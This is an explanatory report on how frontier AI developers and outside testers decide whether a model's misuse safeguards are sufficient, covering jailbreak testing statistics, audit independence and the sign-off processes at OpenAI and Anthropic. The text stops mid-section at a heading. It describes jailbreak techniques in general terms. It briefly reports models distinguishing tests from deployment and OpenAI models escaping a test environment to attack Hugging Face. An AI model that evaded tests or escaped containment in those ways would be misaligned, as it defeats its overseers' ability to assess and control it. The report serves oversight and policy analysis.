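# Who judges whether a frontier AI model's safeguards are good enough for release

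## What it takes to call safeguards sufficient

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The same knowledge that helps a biologist plan an experiment or a programmer find a bug can also help someone culture a pathogen or break into a network. Developers therefore add safeguards before they release a model, and they usually judge for themselves whether those safeguards are good enough, under policies they wrote. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. It adds that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

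A sufficiency verdict is a finding that a model's safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough for a given release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses the safeguards and advises the leadership. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an executive responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

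### Safeguards, thresholds and jailbreaks

Deployment safeguards are the protections around a released model that stop or catch misuse. Some are part of the model, which its developer trains to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside it, through filters that scan what users type and what the model answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and bans on offending accounts. A developer can also limit who gets access to the model. *谷歌发布Gemini 4模型 强调安全防“越狱”* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Caixin, reports that Google opened Gemini 4 Argon only to "trusted" cybersecurity defenders when it launched the model on September 30, 2026. Google said that general release would follow once it had improved the safeguards, according to the same report. Protecting the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it work) from theft is a separate job, which developers call security.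 It affects safeguards because a thief who has the weights can remove them from the model.

A filter strict enough to catch every question about dangerous pathogens will also block some working biologists, so developers do not put the strictest safeguards on every model. Instead, they set a capability threshold in advance, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory, and test new models against it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a typical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, beyond what they could do without generative AI, to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Google sets these thresholds by mapping the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then asking what minimum set of abilities a model would need to make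 one of them possible. It also sets a slightly lower "alert threshold" in case a model reaches the main threshold between two rounds of testing.

Developers tend to test a model's abilities without safeguards and assess its risk with them in place. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, evaluators usually test a version without safeguards, and two executives use the results to assign the model a risk level. The company later assesses residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Developers may apply heavier protections without proof that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

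A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. It might be a role-playing scenario, a request in code, or a long conversation that gradually approaches the forbidden subject. Most jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats the safeguards across a class of forbidden requests. It worries developers far more, because once a skilled person finds it, any number of unskilled people can copy it. Red-teaming is testing safeguards by trying to defeat them as an attacker would.

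Red-teamers nearly always get past a model's safeguards eventually, but the effort required varies widely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested. Between two models released six months apart, the effort its experts needed for a jailbreak differed by a factor of 40, though the stronger protection covered only certain kinds of malicious request. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, took little effort. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that low-skill attackers bypassed its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested, from weapons to cyberattacks. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

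"Sufficient" has to mean something like "hard enough to break, for the people we are worried about, given what they would gain", because no frontier model would qualify if it meant "unbreakable". Applying this standard means judging how hard is hard enough, which people to worry about, and what they would gain.

### Five roles

Five roles matter in judging whether safeguards are sufficient. Different people hold them, but news reports often confuse several of them. For example, when a government institute tests a model before launch, that usually doesn't mean the government approved it, though a headline about the test can easily be read that way.

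- Producing the evidence. The developer's own staff build the safeguards, run the early tests and write up the results. The write-up may take the form of a Safeguards Report, an internal document that sets out the safeguards and the evidence that they work. It may also include a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
- Testing the evidence. Red-teamers and reviewers, inside the company or outside it, look for the holes. They can report that they broke the safeguards in six hours, but that finding alone does not stop a release.
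- Deciding. A person or committee looks at the residual risk and accepts it or doesn't.
- Overruling. Somebody above the decider, such as a chief executive, a board or a government with the legal power, may be able to reverse the decision. This can cut both ways: the power to halt a release that the decider approved is a protection, while the power to ship over the decider's objection is a hole in the process.
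- Publishing. Somebody chooses what the public learns. The usual vehicle is a system card (some companies say model card), a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards that the developer issues with the model.

One person can hold more than one of these roles, and a release can go ahead with one of them unfilled. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card. Google's spokesperson also did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model. Google may well have tested the model thoroughly and decided carefully, but without the model card, nobody outside the company could tell.

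### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Suppose red-teamers make 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and all 300 fail. That looks like a strong result. Let *p* be the chance that any single attempt succeeds. The chance of 300 straight failures is then (1 − *p*)^300, and the highest value of *p* that such a run leaves plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this equal to one in twenty:

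(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01

A model that gives way once in a hundred attempts would still come through the test unbroken 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but 300 failures are not enough to exclude 1%. Now give an attacker 100 attempts at that rate. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63

A patient attacker could therefore have about a 63% chance of success even if every red-team attempt failed. To conclude by the same reasoning that this chance is under 5%, the red team would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

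This calculation rests on a crude model that can understate or overstate the risk. Attempts are not independent, so 300 variations on one trick amount to far fewer than 300 tests, and a red team that never thinks of the right trick will keep failing however many attempts it makes. Attackers also learn. They keep what partly worked, trade methods online and try again when the developer changes something. A fixed success rate per attempt does not describe a universal jailbreak, since the rate is close to zero until somebody finds the method and close to one afterwards. The model can also overstate the risk, because a developer that bans accounts may cut the attacker off after the tenth attempt, and one forbidden answer still leaves an attacker far from a working weapon.

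Tests also have to resemble real use. The red team may have attacked a model and filters that differ from the ones the public will get. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This undermines the measurement of ability more directly than the measurement of safeguards, but judging whether safeguards are sufficient requires both.

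Better testing would narrow all of these gaps but would not close the last one. Even if somebody knew *p* exactly, they would still have to judge how many people will try, how much damage a success could do, what good the model does for everyone else, and how much risk the public should bear for that good. Google acknowledges in its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Its reviewers may weigh how widely the company will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar ones, and what rival models already offer.

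That last factor deserves suspicion because it makes the verdict depend on other companies' carelessness. Google reasons that if a rival's model is just as capable and worse protected, releasing Google's own model adds little to the danger. This is a reasonable claim about cause and effect, since an attacker will go to the easiest source. But it means that insufficient safeguards could become sufficient, with no change in their test results, because another company released an equally capable model with weak protections. If every developer reasons this way, the weakest safeguards in the industry lower the standard for all the others. Google partly acknowledges this problem when it writes that some of its protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

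### Independence, access and disclosure

If the verdict is a judgement, an outsider who cannot repeat it has to decide how much to trust the judge. Three properties of the judge's position are relevant to that decision.

A judge's independence depends on who appoints them, pays them and can dismiss them. An employee whose bonus and career depend on the launch is in a weak position to block it, however honest they are. People are also bad at seeing the flaws in arguments they have built themselves. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues name both confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as hazards when developers write their own safety cases. They reviewed Google DeepMind's published case on whether a model could scheme against its developers, and found new concerns serious enough to affect the scope of the argument.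 That case concerned a model's own conduct rather than misuse by people, but developers face the same hazards when they judge their own safeguards against misuse.

Hiring an outside firm does not by itself solve this, because the developer usually chooses and pays the firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes remedies familiar from financial auditing: compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and industry. It also recommends payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A government institute does not rely on the developer for pay, but if it tests only by agreement, it still needs the developer's permission.

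Access means which version of the model, safeguards, usage logs and internal documents the judge gets to see. Testers who receive a model without its filters can learn a good deal about its abilities but nothing about whether the filters work. If they get the filters but not the logs, they cannot tell whether anyone at the company would have noticed their attack. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels and place the best current practice at level one, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At level four, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

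Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. They want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

Disclosure covers what the judge or the developer may publish, and who can edit it first. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a report that explained exactly how the red team got past the safeguards would help attackers do the same. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted reports for the public, so long as boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text. They object that assessors now get access through private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can heavily influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Public commitments can also let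 developers withhold information. Those that Google signed at the Seoul summit include transparency about safety evaluations, but, as Fortune noted, with an exception for information whose release would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

### How far a verdict should move an outsider

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, lets us put rough numbers on this. All figures below are invented. Suppose an outsider is 70% confident that a model's safeguards suffice, and then hears that a judge has passed them. The outsider's new confidence depends on how often this judge passes good safeguards and how often the same judge passes bad ones.

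Take a strict judge who passes 95% of good safeguards and 20% of bad ones. The outsider's revised confidence is

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 / 0.725 ≈ 92%

A lenient judge, who passes 98% of good safeguards and 70% of bad ones, gives

(0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.686 / 0.896 ≈ 77%

| Invented judge | Passes good safeguards | Passes bad safeguards | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
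|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 92% | 13% |
| Lenient | 98% | 70% | 77% | 13% |

The lenient judge is slightly better at recognising good safeguards, but their approval is still weak evidence because they usually approve bad safeguards too. A pass is valuable almost entirely because the judge is willing and able to fail bad safeguards. Less obviously, the last column shows that a rejection from the lenient judge counts against the safeguards as much as one from the strict judge. Outsiders should therefore take a rejection very seriously when it comes from an in-house reviewer who nearly always approves, though they may never hear of it.

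Weak independence and poor access both increase the share of bad safeguards that get through. A judge who fears losing a contract may let a flaw pass, and even an honest judge who never saw the monitoring logs will miss a flaw there. Disclosure need not make the judge more accurate, but it lets outsiders estimate how accurate the judge is and limits the developer's power to choose which verdicts they hear. If a developer quietly consults five strict judges, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes only a favourable verdict, bad safeguards have a 67% chance of earning at least one pass (1 − 0.8^5). An outsider who knew about this practice should raise their confidence that the safeguards are sufficient from 70% to only about 78%, roughly the same as after a pass from one lenient judge. An outsider who did not know would mistakenly raise it to 92%.

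These rates are hard to learn for real judges. A mistaken pass comes to light only if somebody later breaks the safeguards and the break becomes public. In practice, an outsider has to infer the rates from who employs the judge, what the judge saw, and whether the judge has ever rejected a set of safeguards.

### Sign-off at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three large developers differ widely in how precisely they say who decides. Under version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google releases a model that has reached a threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. The framework does not identify that function. In an update on its AI responsibility work, Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The newsletter commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several of the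 changes but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

Meta is the most specific. Its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Meta also writes that deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval, and the director works under that officer, so the Chief AI Officer seems to have the final say. Alexandr Wang held the post in November 2026, according to *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The Chief AI Officer also oversees the whole evaluation and mitigation process, so both the work that produces the evidence and the release decision fall under one person. Meta's board oversees regulatory compliance, but the framework gives it no vote on individual releases. Meta publishes a preparedness report with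 each release, which it may redact, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

xAI, the developer of Grok, names nobody. In the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and leaves out who does the determining. The company does assign "risk owners", but they appear under incident reporting, where their job is to mitigate identified risks and watch for critical incidents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists xAI among 12 companies with accountability provisions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such a provision evidently need not say whose signature a release requires.

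## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Unlike xAI, OpenAI has put in writing who reviews a model's safeguards, what the reviewers read and who can overrule them. The rules are in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, gives its advice, and then the chief executive or a designee decides.

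The framework covers only severe harm, which by OpenAI's definition means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold and a "Critical" threshold for more dangerous abilities. No model reached a Critical threshold until Astra did in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field.

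OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late September, it was still working on a framework for its newer practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

### From test results to a recommendation

Before a launch, OpenAI staff first run automated tests of what the model can do. They use a version that almost never refuses requests, because an attacker may find a way past the refusals. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report and can find that the model has reached a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming by experts. The scores do not bind the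 group, which also considers how sound the tests were.

OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff make the case for this in a Safeguards Report, which should contain:

- the ways in which this release could lead to severe harm, each matched with the safeguards and security controls meant to prevent it
- details of how well those safeguards work
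- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limitations of the information in the report.

Asking staff to list the limitations partly addresses the confirmation bias that Barrett and colleagues warned of, but the same staff decide which limitations are notable.

The SAG then weighs the model's level of ability, the harm that could result, the safeguards and the evidence for them, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. It judges the harm using a threat model, which is a detailed account of who might cause the harm and how, and consults experts when needed. It judges the baseline by whether other companies have released models above the same thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards.

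The Safety Advisory Group can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of how well they work, or find them insufficient. In that last case, it can recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release, such as one to fewer users. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which encourages it to look for conditions that would allow a launch.

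OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards and need little new testing, so one SAG verdict can support many releases. This saves a lot of work, but if the SAG misses a flaw in the original safeguards, later releases may have it too.

### What counts as sufficient

A Safeguards Report can rest on three kinds of claim about malicious users. OpenAI offers the examples below as illustrations rather than a checklist.

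| Claim | What has to be true | Possible safeguards | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model | Training the model to refuse; filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data | Red-teaming that measures success for a given amount of resources; public jailbreak bounties |
| Usage monitoring | If the model does help, OpenAI stops or catches the user before the misuse reaches an unacceptable scale | Automated filters, human investigators, account bans | How much misuse the monitors catch; how fast staff fix a known jailbreak; how many accounts a red-teamer can open undetected |
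| Trust-based access | The people who get access will not use it to cause severe harm | Identity checks; keeping the most dangerous abilities for trusted customers | Release to gradually wider groups, with close monitoring for abuse |

These claims can back each other up. A developer that relies on monitoring accepts that some jailbreaks will work and counts on catching the attacker in time. That may work if building a weapon takes months of questions, but it may not if a single answer is enough. Under the framework, staff must cover every "plausible known" path to severe harm with at least one of the three claims. The requirement doesn't cover paths that nobody has thought of.

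The framework contains no numerical pass mark for safeguards. OpenAI requires staff to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so it may well have numbers internally. A single number for all releases would be hard to defend, since a 95% refusal rate could be ample for one danger and far too low for another. But without a published number for a given release, an outsider cannot tell whether the safeguards passed comfortably, barely passed, or passed because someone lowered the threshold.

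The 2025 version dropped one weak test, in which OpenAI reran its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. OpenAI now calls this approach "flawed" without explaining why. One obvious flaw is that a model that refuses test questions will score low even if a simple jailbreak would get it to answer them.

### When a rival releases something worse

OpenAI, like Google, takes account of rivals' models, but with explicit conditions. A clause on "marginal risk" lets it lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that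 they are. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), repeats these conditions.

Public acknowledgement is the best part of the clause, because outsiders would at least know that the standard had dropped. Staying ahead of the rival is a much weaker protection, since almost any safeguards would beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. If a model like that crossed the High threshold, the real limit on OpenAI would be the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

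The SAG already weighs baseline risk from rivals, among other factors, in ordinary verdicts, where OpenAI has no duty to announce anything. The framework does not explain how far a rival's carelessness can influence an ordinary verdict before OpenAI has to invoke the clause.

OpenAI's commitments on outside testing are looser still. It will have third parties stress-test the safeguards if it decides a release warrants this and high-quality testing is available. The SAG "may" also seek independent expert opinions on the evidence. OpenAI has used outside testers a good deal, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, credits it with "strong external testing". But OpenAI could cut back that testing without breaking its own rules.

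### Who can overrule whom

Appendix B of the framework places the SAG under OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designates. The leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. After the SAG makes its recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, accepts any residual risk and decides whether to release the model. The leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, which means the group, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

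That rule has a reasonable purpose, since a committee that could stop a launch by never finishing its review would have a veto nobody gave it. But the rule also lets the leadership release a model without a verdict from the SAG. OpenAI's promise to release High models only with sufficient safeguards would still apply, but the people who wanted the launch would judge whether they had kept it. Because terms are short, a member who annoys the leadership can also be gone within a year without being fired.

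Staff might find out about an override, because OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. The public gets less information. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a major release and any other decisive information about the model, but the framework does not expressly require it to reveal that the SAG had objected.

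In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, OpenAI records why a model's risks are acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". It refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who decides. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI at two advocacy groups, objects that the newer document is weaker, partly because it does not make the SAG responsible for determining whether safeguards are sufficient.

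Within OpenAI, only the board can overrule the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Fortune (2025) describes the committee as a four-person panel, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to halt releases it finds unsafe. The committee's role became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for concessions, including that the committee, which belongs to the OpenAI nonprofit, can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release.

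In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee's requests for more information had also held up models many other times. Kolter added that the committee had met no pushback.

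This testimony suggests that the committee does not approve every model automatically, but it is limited evidence. The quoted portion does not identify the two models or explain the delays, and we cannot judge how strict the committee is without knowing how many models it has reviewed. The delays also may not have concerned misuse. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune published, that the committee considers the whole range of safety issues, and Fortune's examples range from weapons to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

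Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. Its members serve part-time, and as of September 2026 there was no public sign that it had its own staff. Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The company's charter requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety decisions and ignore shareholders' financial interests, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they do.

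### The verdict on ChatGPT Agent

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It was the first OpenAI model to get a High rating in biology. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, on the SAG's recommendation. Earlier models were already close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could carry a model over it without any one of them looking important.

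The evidence on ChatGPT Agent's abilities was mixed. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and on average rated its success at their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would mostly help people who already had laboratory experience, but it made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the model ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. The model answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Fortune (2025) quoted an assessment that ChatGPT Agent without safeguards could "offer advice closer to a subject matter expert".

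The precaution counts in the SAG's favour, since a group that only wanted to please the leadership could have waited for proof. But it was also fairly easy to take. A High rating requires safeguards, and OpenAI had been preparing them for more than a year, so the rating did not have to stop the launch. OpenAI later took the same approach with GPT-5's reasoning model.

It was harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI worried most about someone who keeps probing the model over weeks or months. It trained the model to refuse any help with weapons and to avoid detailed, usable advice on biology that could be used for good or harm. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second, slower model, which checked whether the content was too dangerous to show. OpenAI could also ban users or, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

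OpenAI published test results for each layer. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time based on its training alone. The fast filter caught 96% of biology-related content. The second model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

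OpenAI did not combine these figures into one rate for the whole system. A rough attempt shows why that would be difficult. Suppose that the layers fail independently and that the test sets are comparable. The two filters together would catch 0.96 × 0.838 ≈ 80% of dangerous answers, and the share of hard prompts that got past everything would be

(1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4%. Neither assumption is safe. OpenAI built the test sets differently, and a good jailbreak may fool several layers at once, which would push the rate up. On the other hand, OpenAI picked unusually hard examples, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. The published numbers are compatible with strong protection and with a serious hole.

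People attacking the whole product found some weaknesses, though fewer. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates sent in 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI fixed those before release or decided on review that the content was allowed. The red-teamers had worked with early versions of the filters, and the card contains no results from a repeat of the exercise on the final configuration. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on the product and found three partial weaknesses. It found the product harder to jailbreak than comparable models, but warned that the system's heavy reliance on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use could become a single point of failure. Government testers attacked prototypes too, and OpenAI patched the universal attacks they found.

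OpenAI also tested its enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic through its normal review process. The process queued all the active red-teamers for human review, and staff banned them. This is good evidence that OpenAI can catch people who attack constantly, but weaker evidence that it can catch someone who asks one careful question a week.

Another test examined whether ChatGPT Agent, with safeguards on, would help novices. People without a biology background took hour-long quizzes on making anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin, using either ChatGPT Agent or only search engines and other ordinary resources. Average scores with and without ChatGPT Agent were 50.5% and 44.7% on abrin, and 36.9% and 37.8% on anthrax. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations. The results are evidence against an effect that large, but the study could have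 missed a moderate one. Yet OpenAI cites the study in its closing argument as showing that novices were "unable to gain significant uplift", which is a broader claim than ruling out a large effect. An hour-long quiz is also a poor match for a threat that OpenAI expects to unfold over weeks or months.

OpenAI accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered this risk sufficiently minimized because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who tried might get banned, and OpenAI expected to spot and fix any that became public. Fixing public jailbreaks does little to stop an attacker who finds one and keeps it secret. OpenAI also listed smaller remaining risks. For example, dangerous details might briefly appear in the visible record of the model's work before a filter blocked the final answer, and users might piece together harmful information by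 asking harmless-looking questions.

This is more than many developers publish, and an outsider can find real weaknesses in it. But it is OpenAI's argument for the safeguards and says little about the SAG. OpenAI writes that the group recommended the High rating and that the internal Safeguards Report informed the group's finding that the safeguards were sufficient. The card does not name the members, record any disagreement or mention whether the group asked for more tests before it agreed. The full Safeguards Report contains details that could help attackers, but OpenAI could publish a count of the votes, or a sentence on what the group found least convincing, without that risk.

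The card is also vague on security. The framework requires a High model to have security controls that meet a High standard. The online review *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had met that standard, and that outsiders could hardly have checked.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SAG works largely from reports, so the quality of its verdicts depends on the people who write those reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them (covered by Engadget in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the change came at the end of July,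 weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article on August 18.

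Both sides say that different senior people are responsible for different risks, and much of their disagreement is about whether to still call that a team. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to work on AI that improves itself.

The Next Web gives arguments for both readings. Specialists who work alongside the engineers know the systems better, and warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten. But when the work is divided by subject, no single team has an overall view of the risks, and the people who raise concerns may sit inside the teams trying to ship the product. For the SAG, the reporting line probably matters more than the name. The specialists have some distance from the product teams if they do answer to the head of safety, but if in practice they answer to the product teams, the SAG will be reading evidence from people with a stake in the launch.

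### Should insiders be the judges?

Insiders have the advantage of seeing the filters' internal reasoning, the usage logs and the full Safeguards Report, and they know which tests the company ran and dropped. They can also respond quickly to a dangerous flaw, because the SAG has a fast-track procedure, while an outside body might still be arranging access. The company also has less reason to worry if an employee learns how to break the safeguards than if an outsider does.

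These are mostly arguments for giving the judge good access, not for having the CEO appoint the judge. OpenAI gave the British government's testers its monitors' reasoning and its internal policy text while they attacked ChatGPT Agent, and it has since let outside assessors work inside the company. Outsiders can evidently learn much of what insiders know and keep it confidential. Speed is a better argument for an inside judge, but mainly in emergencies, since a planned launch can usually wait a week.

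The conflict of interest is harder to fix. SAG members are leaders of a company that gains from releasing models, and the person who makes the release decision can remove them from the group. The precautionary rating for ChatGPT Agent suggests that they take the job seriously. But the hardest case for them is a model that is commercially important, nearly safe enough and already late, when every pressure on them favours approval. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes a comment from the publication Transformer that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

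The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end the leadership's power to override the SAG. That would give the group a veto, but a CEO who could no longer overrule the group would have a stronger reason to appoint members who are unlikely to object. A veto would therefore achieve little unless someone else appointed the members or they had longer terms. OpenAI could make a smaller change immediately by publishing how often the SAG has found safeguards insufficient and how often the leadership has gone ahead anyway. Publishing those figures would not help an attacker, and it would help everyone else judge how much the group's approval is worth.

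## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and chief executive together decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, whereas OpenAI's SAG only gives advice. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The ASL-3 standard has one part for deployment safeguards and another for protecting the model's weights from theft.

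Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the rules. A model needed both halves of ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The baseline was what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

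### From the Safeguards Report to the decision

Version 2.2 set out these steps:

1. Anthropic compiles a Safeguards Report, which argues that the protections meet the standard and makes a recommendation about deployment. The policy does not specify which staff write it.
2. Internal teams that know the work comment on the report. Anthropic also consults outside experts during the assessment. On high-stakes questions, the CEO and the RSO "will likely" collect internal and external comments before they decide. Otherwise the comments may come later and serve mainly to improve future reports.
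3. The CEO and the RSO decide whether the safeguards meet the standard and settle any questions about deployment.
4. If they decide to go ahead, they first send their decision, the report and the comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.
5. Anthropic reviews and re-approves the safeguards at least once a year.

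The board and the Trust heard about a release before it happened, but the policy gave neither of them a vote on it. It set no minimum notice, so the papers could arrive the evening before a launch. It also did not specify what would happen if the CEO and the RSO disagreed. The RSO had a separate duty to approve deployment decisions, which suggests that the officer could veto a launch, a power the SAG lacks.

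If the safeguards fell short, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further training. The CEO and the RSO could approve stopgaps that gave the same level of assurance, such as switching to a weaker model for questions in a dangerous field. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model.

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month as the release, and made the security half of ASL-3 slightly easier to meet. Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. It reasoned that would-be weapon makers are more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning is plausible, and the board had to approve the change, but Anthropic was still able to loosen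 its own standard shortly before having to meet it.

### The argument that the safeguards were enough

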